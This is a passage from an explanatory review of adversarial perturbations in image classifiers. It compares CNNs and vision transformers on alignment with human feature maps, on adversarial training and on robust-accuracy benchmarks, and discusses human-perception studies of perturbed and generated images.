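| Source models | 283, attacked individually | Two CNNs together, or two ViTs together |
| Comparison | Marked parts of the original object | People's judgement of the chosen class |

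How a perturbation changes recognisable features depends especially on the goal of the attack. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* found that untargeted attacks mostly weaken features already in the photograph, while targeted attacks tend to add features of the new class. The researchers made these patterns visible by averaging perturbations from 270 networks. People shown only the averaged untargeted perturbations correctly chose the original object from 20 options 80.7% of the time, because the perturbations contained a kind of photographic negative of it. When a targeted attack aimed to have a hen classified as a cock, the average perturbation made the bird's crest larger and redder.

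The same paper shows that where a perturbation falls affects how well it fools a model. Averaged untargeted perturbations of about five grey levels, restricted to the object, reduced the average accuracy of four CNNs from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%. Restricted to the background, they reduced it only to between 61% and 69%, even though the background covered a slightly larger area. But an attack can hide a frog's features without adding anything that looks like another animal.

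The edges in ViT perturbations are also consistent with their low alignment. Veerabadran and colleagues' examples seemed to follow the outlines of objects, but players marked the parts that best identify an object, such as an animal's face. A perturbation that traces an elephant's back and legs could therefore have a low correlation with a map centred on its head. Bhojanapalli and colleagues saw the largest changes around the foreground object for both ViTs and ResNets, but the two types of model could still differ in how well those changes match the most important parts.

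Fel and colleagues similarly distinguish between where a model finds important features and how it uses them. Two observers can rely on the same part of a photograph and draw different conclusions from it. So neither high alignment nor a preference for one model's perturbations establishes that a model sees objects as people do.

To measure both properties in one experiment, researchers could use several CNNs and ViTs to make targeted perturbations of equal size for photographs that have ClickMe maps. They could then ask one group of people which picture looks more like the target class, and time another group as they name the original object. If this account is right, alignment should predict how much a perturbation slows recognition better than it predicts which picture looks more like the target class.

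### Later work on alignment

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, again found that alignment with ClickMe maps declines among the most accurate models. This time they used smoothed gradients, so the decline is unlikely to come only from pixel-level noise. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had the highest alignment and accounted for about half of the variation in people's maps. They also tested how well models predicted recordings from neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex. Among the more accurate models, architecture type did not explain which ones predicted the recordings better.

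*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes adversarial examples to a severe mismatch between machine and human perception. It found signs of alignment only in the most robust networks, and only for some classes. The adversarially trained ResNet's high score fits this finding, but EVA tolerates fairly large perturbations even though it aligns poorly with ClickMe maps.

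Size and training also affect how closely ViTs match people's judgements of image quality. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, used 25 photographs, each distorted in 24 ways at five strengths, and people's ratings of how visible each change was. They measured the distance between a ViT's outputs for each distorted copy and its original. A model matches people's ratings if this distance is large for the distortions that people find most visible.

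Larger ViTs agreed less with people's ratings, and so did ViTs trained more times on the same images. Stronger data augmentation and regularisation, which usually help a model classify new images, also reduced agreement. Increasing the number of different training images from 1.3 million to 13 million made little difference when the total number of images used in training, counting repeats, stayed the same.

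The study used ordinary distortions, not adversarial perturbations, and included no CNNs, so it can't show which architecture agrees better with people. But the differences between ViTs suggest that EVA's very large size and extensive training may contribute to its low alignment as much as its use of attention does. Comparing small and large versions of one transformer, with the same training data and image size, would help separate these factors.

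## What changes when the models are trained to resist attack?

Adversarial training attacks the model during training so that it learns to classify perturbed images correctly. Most of the models discussed so far had standard training, and AutoAttack reduces their accuracy to almost zero with perturbations of four grey levels. The best adversarially trained models still classify about 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly under perturbations of that size. The perturbations that fool them look different from those that fool standard models, and people respond to them much more strongly.

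### Training on the worst case

Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the largest loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, f_θ is the model with those weights, δ is the perturbation and E is the average over the labelled training images. Each training step first handles the inner problem by running a few steps of PGD against the current weights to find a damaging perturbation. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. The next training step needs a new attack because the old perturbations may no longer be the most damaging.

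These repeated attacks require a lot of computation. The usual ten-step attack on CIFAR-10 makes each training step take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

Robust models also tend to be less accurate on unperturbed images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet models with the published accuracy of the same architectures after standard training. The robust models were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average, and only one was more accurate than its standard counterpart. For many architectures, Bunzel used the accuracy from the original training recipe, which newer recipes have improved on, so the real gap may be larger.

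### Why the perturbations become visible

A linear classifier shows what the inner maximum does to a model. Let y be +1 for a panda and −1 for a gibbon. The margin y(w·x + b) is then positive when the classifier is right. FGSM, the best attack on a linear model, lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. Adversarial training therefore minimises

log(1 + exp(−[y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁]))

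Suppose the average value of one pixel differs between pandas and gibbons, and lies s grey levels from the midpoint in each class. A weight of size w on that pixel adds w·s to the average margin but lets the attacker remove w·ε. The net contribution is

w · (s − ε)

If an attacker can change each pixel by up to four levels, a pixel with s = 1 helps the attacker more than the classifier, so training pushes its weight towards zero. A pixel inside a panda's black eye patch might have s = 40, and would keep nine-tenths of its contribution under attack. The trained classifier stops using the faint cues that made the standard classifier easy to fool. To get the label "gibbon", an attacker now has to lighten the eye patches by much more than four levels. People would notice that change, and the animal would look less like a panda to them too.

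The argument is only suggestive for deep networks, which combine pixels in more complicated ways, but experiments point in the same direction. Croce and Hein placed an adversarial square at every position in a photograph and mapped how much it raised the loss. For adversarially trained models, the loss was highest where the photograph showed features specific to its class. The maps for standard models had no such pattern. In a standard DeiT-S, most attention heads gave sparse, similar maps, while after adversarial training different heads highlighted different parts of the object. Both observations come from example images.

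Robust transformers may also depend less on the patch grid. In an appendix, Croce and Hein show perturbations for standard models, and a grid is visible in the perturbations for models that cut the image into separate patches, more strongly for DeiT than for XCiT. The standard DeiT-S was especially sensitive to squares aligned with this grid, but the adversarially trained version was not. Of the three models compared, DeiT-S was the easiest to fool with a square before adversarial training and the hardest after it. It kept 21.4% accuracy, compared with 18.7% for XCiT-S and 14.5% for ResNet-50, although all three had been trained only against faint changes to the whole image.

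Gaziv and colleagues found that a ResNet-50's perturbations could change which animal people named only if the network had been adversarially trained. This is the strongest evidence that these perturbations carry meaning for people, but their comparison can't show whether a robust transformer would influence people's answers more or less than a robust CNN.

### Robust accuracy at four grey levels

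The table gives AutoAttack results for four adversarially trained models, which Reznik and colleagues checked on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Both the training and the test used a budget of four grey levels.

| Model | Type | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy, no attack (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | CNN | 44.5 | 71.0 | 42.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86.6 | 74.7 | 49.7 |
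| ConvNeXt-L | CNN | 197.8 | 78.8 | 60.1 |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 196.5 | 79.7 | 62.3 |

Robust accuracy in the table rises more clearly with model size than it follows architecture. ViT-B leads ResNet-101 by 7.5 points but has almost twice as many parameters. ConvNeXt-L, a CNN, leads ViT-B by 10 points and has more than twice ViT-B's parameters. Training also differed. ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L trained for 300 epochs with strong data augmentation, while ResNet-101 had a shorter schedule and a different optimiser. Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L are the most closely matched pair, and their results differ by 22 images out of 1,000.

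Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain a public leaderboard, *RobustBench*, that includes better-matched pairs. Two of the pairs below come from ARES, which also supplied the training recipes for the four models above. Singh, Croce and Hein trained the other two pairs for *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, using a scheme meant to suit both architectures. They also gave all the models in these two pairs a convolutional stem, which replaces the usual patch layer with a few overlapping convolutions.

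| Trained by | CNN | Robust accuracy (%) | Transformer | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | ConvNeXt-B | 55.82 | Swin-B | 56.16 |
| ARES | ConvNeXt-L | 58.48 | Swin-L | 59.56 |
| Singh and colleagues | ConvNeXt-T | 49.46 | ViT-S | 48.08 |
| Singh and colleagues | ConvNeXt-B | 56.14 | ViT-B | 54.66 |

The transformer leads in the ARES pairs and the CNN leads in the other two, always by less than 1.5 percentage points. ViT-S is about a fifth smaller than ConvNeXt-T. If each test used 5,000 images, as the leaderboard's example command does, each figure has a standard error of about 0.7 points. These pairs give little reason to think either architecture is inherently more robust after adversarial training.

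Changing the training recipe makes far more difference. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), a ViT-B trained for only ten epochs reached 28.8% robust accuracy, and a modified procedure raised this to 34.6%. The ViT-B in the first table reached 49.7%. The test images may differ, but sampling can't explain a gap of 15 to 21 points between models with the same architecture.

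Training every model with the same recipe doesn't settle whether transformers are more robust than CNNs either. *Towards Efficient Adversarial Training on Vision Transformers* (2022) kept all settings identical at a budget of two grey levels and found transformers consistently more robust than CNNs with similar accuracy on unperturbed images. Bai and colleagues had found the two equally robust once the ResNet used the transformer's activation function. A shared recipe can also put transformers at a disadvantage. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) found that the strong data augmentation of standard training carried over well to adversarial training for ResNet-50 but not for the transformer XCiT-S, so testing only that recipe would have wrongly suggested that transformers are unsuited to adversarial training.

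The top two entries on the ImageNet leaderboard are both Swin-L transformers, with robust accuracies of 59.68% and 59.56%. The best model without attention, ConvNeXt-L, is fifth. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, at eight grey levels, Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet, a CNN, is first with 73.71%, and the highest transformer is 44th with 57.58%. The CIFAR-10 ranking probably reflects what researchers have chosen to train and submit more than what transformers can do. The leading CNNs learned from tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images.

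Even the ranking of the most robust models depends on the attack used to test them. A WideResNet with an added component called MeanSparse scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which would rank it first, but a version of the attack adapted to that component lowered the score to 73.10%. Bunzel's comparison still lists it as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, based on the higher score.

### What patches and overlap contribute

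Individual components may predict robustness better than architecture labels do. Croce and Hein turned a ResNet-50 into a ConvNeXt piece by piece, with one of the pieces being GELU, a smooth activation function common in transformers. They gave each version a short run of adversarial training against L-infinity perturbations, then tested it against both L-infinity and L2 perturbations. The L2 budget of 2 allows less total change than the L-infinity budget, but it lets an attacker make large changes to a few pixels, which did not happen in training.

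| Version of ResNet-50 | L-infinity, four grey levels (%) | L2 norm of 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.1 | 16.7 |
| With GELU | 29.6 | 13.6 |
| With a patch layer at the input | 27.4 | 35.4 |
| With both | 33.4 | 37.6 |

Adding the patch layer without attention more than doubled robust accuracy under L2. It barely changed robust accuracy under L-infinity until the researchers also added GELU. They suggest that a patch layer compresses each separate block of pixels, which makes the two kinds of attack more alike for the model.

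The same pattern appeared after a longer training run. DeiT-S and an ordinary ResNet-50 had similar accuracy under the L-infinity attack they had trained against, at 35.6% and 36.7%. Under an L2 attack, which they had not trained against, the transformer's accuracy was 40.1% and the ResNet's was 19.2%. A ResNet with a patch layer, GELU and wider convolutions that process each channel separately reached 34.3% under L2. Most of the transformer's advantage under L2 could therefore come from design features that can also be used in a CNN.

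By contrast, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, recommend overlapping convolutions in the first layer. They also started from a ResNet-50, and measured accuracy under ten steps of PGD at four grey levels. Separate 4-pixel patches raised accuracy from 30.6% to 31.7%. Increasing the overlap between patches raised it steadily, up to 33.2% when the window moved one pixel at a time. Peng and colleagues tested only L-infinity attacks, so the two results are compatible if separate patches mainly help against concentrated changes.

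The new input layer and changes to depth, width and activation function together raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a ResNet-101 from 39.8% to 46.3%. This 6.5-point gain is almost as large as ViT-B's lead over ResNet-101 in the four-model table.

### When the perturbation changes what the picture shows

A robustness benchmark counts an error whenever the model's answer differs from the original label. This is reasonable only if that label still fits the perturbed image. If attacks on robust models change images in meaningful ways, some of the answers counted as errors could be ones that people would give too.

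Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with their leading CIFAR-10 model. Under AutoAttack with a budget of eight grey levels, the model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people and GPT-4 then classified each of these images and rated their confidence as high or low. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not.

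About 39% of the invalid images were what the researchers call deceptive, meaning that most participants made the same mistake as the model. For example, one attacked picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to them. The other invalid images were ambiguous and showed nothing clearly.

The researchers then estimated how people would score on the whole benchmark. They assumed that people would be right on all 7,371 images that the model had classified correctly, and added the number each person got right among the other 2,629. The average was 90.5%. Their separate forecast of how robust accuracy grows with model size and training data also levelled off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power.

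So 100% may be the wrong goal on CIFAR-10 at eight grey levels. A model that changed its answer exactly when people did would still lose points, so the gap between 73.7% and 100% overstates how far the model is from human performance. The researchers propose removing invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their model's score to 79.5%.

Three people is a very small sample for such a conclusion. All of them were members of the research team and knew what the study was about. Each classified the attacked images before seeing the unperturbed versions, so the originals couldn't give away the answers, but three people can't show how much observers in general would differ. A larger group of outsiders might accept more or fewer of the images.

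The correction to the score is also one-sided. Nobody checked the 7,371 images that the model got right, so removing invalid images could only raise its score. The attack targeted this one network, and attacking another would produce different perturbed images, with a different share of invalid ones, so 90% is not a fixed ceiling. The figure also doesn't carry over directly to ImageNet, where the photographs are larger and the usual perturbation budget is half as big.

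*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a similar effect with a different defence, which combines predictions from many layers of a ResNet-152. Fort showed a lecture audience two images that had fooled the model with perturbations of eight grey levels, along with a short list of classes. Most people took a perturbed house for a road and a perturbed sea for a mountain, as the model had. This was an informal poll on two hand-picked images, so it illustrates the effect without measuring it.

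### Pictures on which robust models disagree

People may respond to some of a robust model's perturbations as the model does and still classify pictures quite differently from the model. Reznik and colleagues looked for such differences in the four models from the ImageNet table by generating 1,008 pictures on which pairs of models disagree.

No photograph was perturbed. BigGAN, an image generator, made each picture from a list of random numbers and a mixture of two classes. For two models f₁ and f₂ and two classes A and B, the researchers searched for the input that minimises

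−log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x)

where x is the generated picture. The sum is small only if one model is confident of A and the other is equally confident of B. The search needs no gradients. It tries 22 candidates at a time and moves towards the better ones. Eight classes, including lion, race car and container ship, gave 56 ordered pairs, and the researchers kept three pictures for each of these and for each of the six pairs of models. Four of the model pairs set a CNN against a transformer, and the other two set a CNN against a CNN and a transformer against a transformer.

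Each model predicted people's choices at about chance on pictures designed to make it disagree with another model, while the majority vote of other people predicted them correctly 85% to 87% of the time. The models did no better on pictures where everyone gave the same answer. When people said they were certain, the models agreed with them 48.0% to 52.6% of the time.

The design guaranteed that the four scores would average 50%, because each picture offered two labels and the two models being compared always favoured opposite ones, so every human answer agreed with exactly one of them. But the scores didn't all have to be close to 50%. If one model had shared people's category boundaries, it would have won nearly every contest and scored about 86%, leaving the other three with an average of 38%. When Reznik and colleagues simulated observers who followed one model's preferences, that model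 scored between 85% and 88%. The human results therefore rule out a clear winner among the four.

It is weaker evidence of how far robust models in general are from people. To measure that, the researchers used 17 other robust models from RobustBench that had not been used to make the pictures. On average, these models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Pairs of these models agreed no more often than models and people did, at 67.2%. The more robust models did not reliably agree with people more often, although with only 17 models a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance.

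The finer analysis that included confidence showed a weak match with people for only the two CNNs. Reznik and colleagues do not attribute this to architecture, because the models also differed in training and the study had only one trained copy of each. With single copies, a difference between ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L could come from their random starting weights.

The results don't mean that adversarial training failed. It trains a model to give the same answer for any image within four grey levels of a training photograph. The generated pictures lie well outside that range, where the training objective doesn't directly constrain the boundary between "lion" and "race car". Gaziv and colleagues, by contrast, made limited changes to real photographs. A model can use some of the features that people rely on without drawing the same boundaries between classes.
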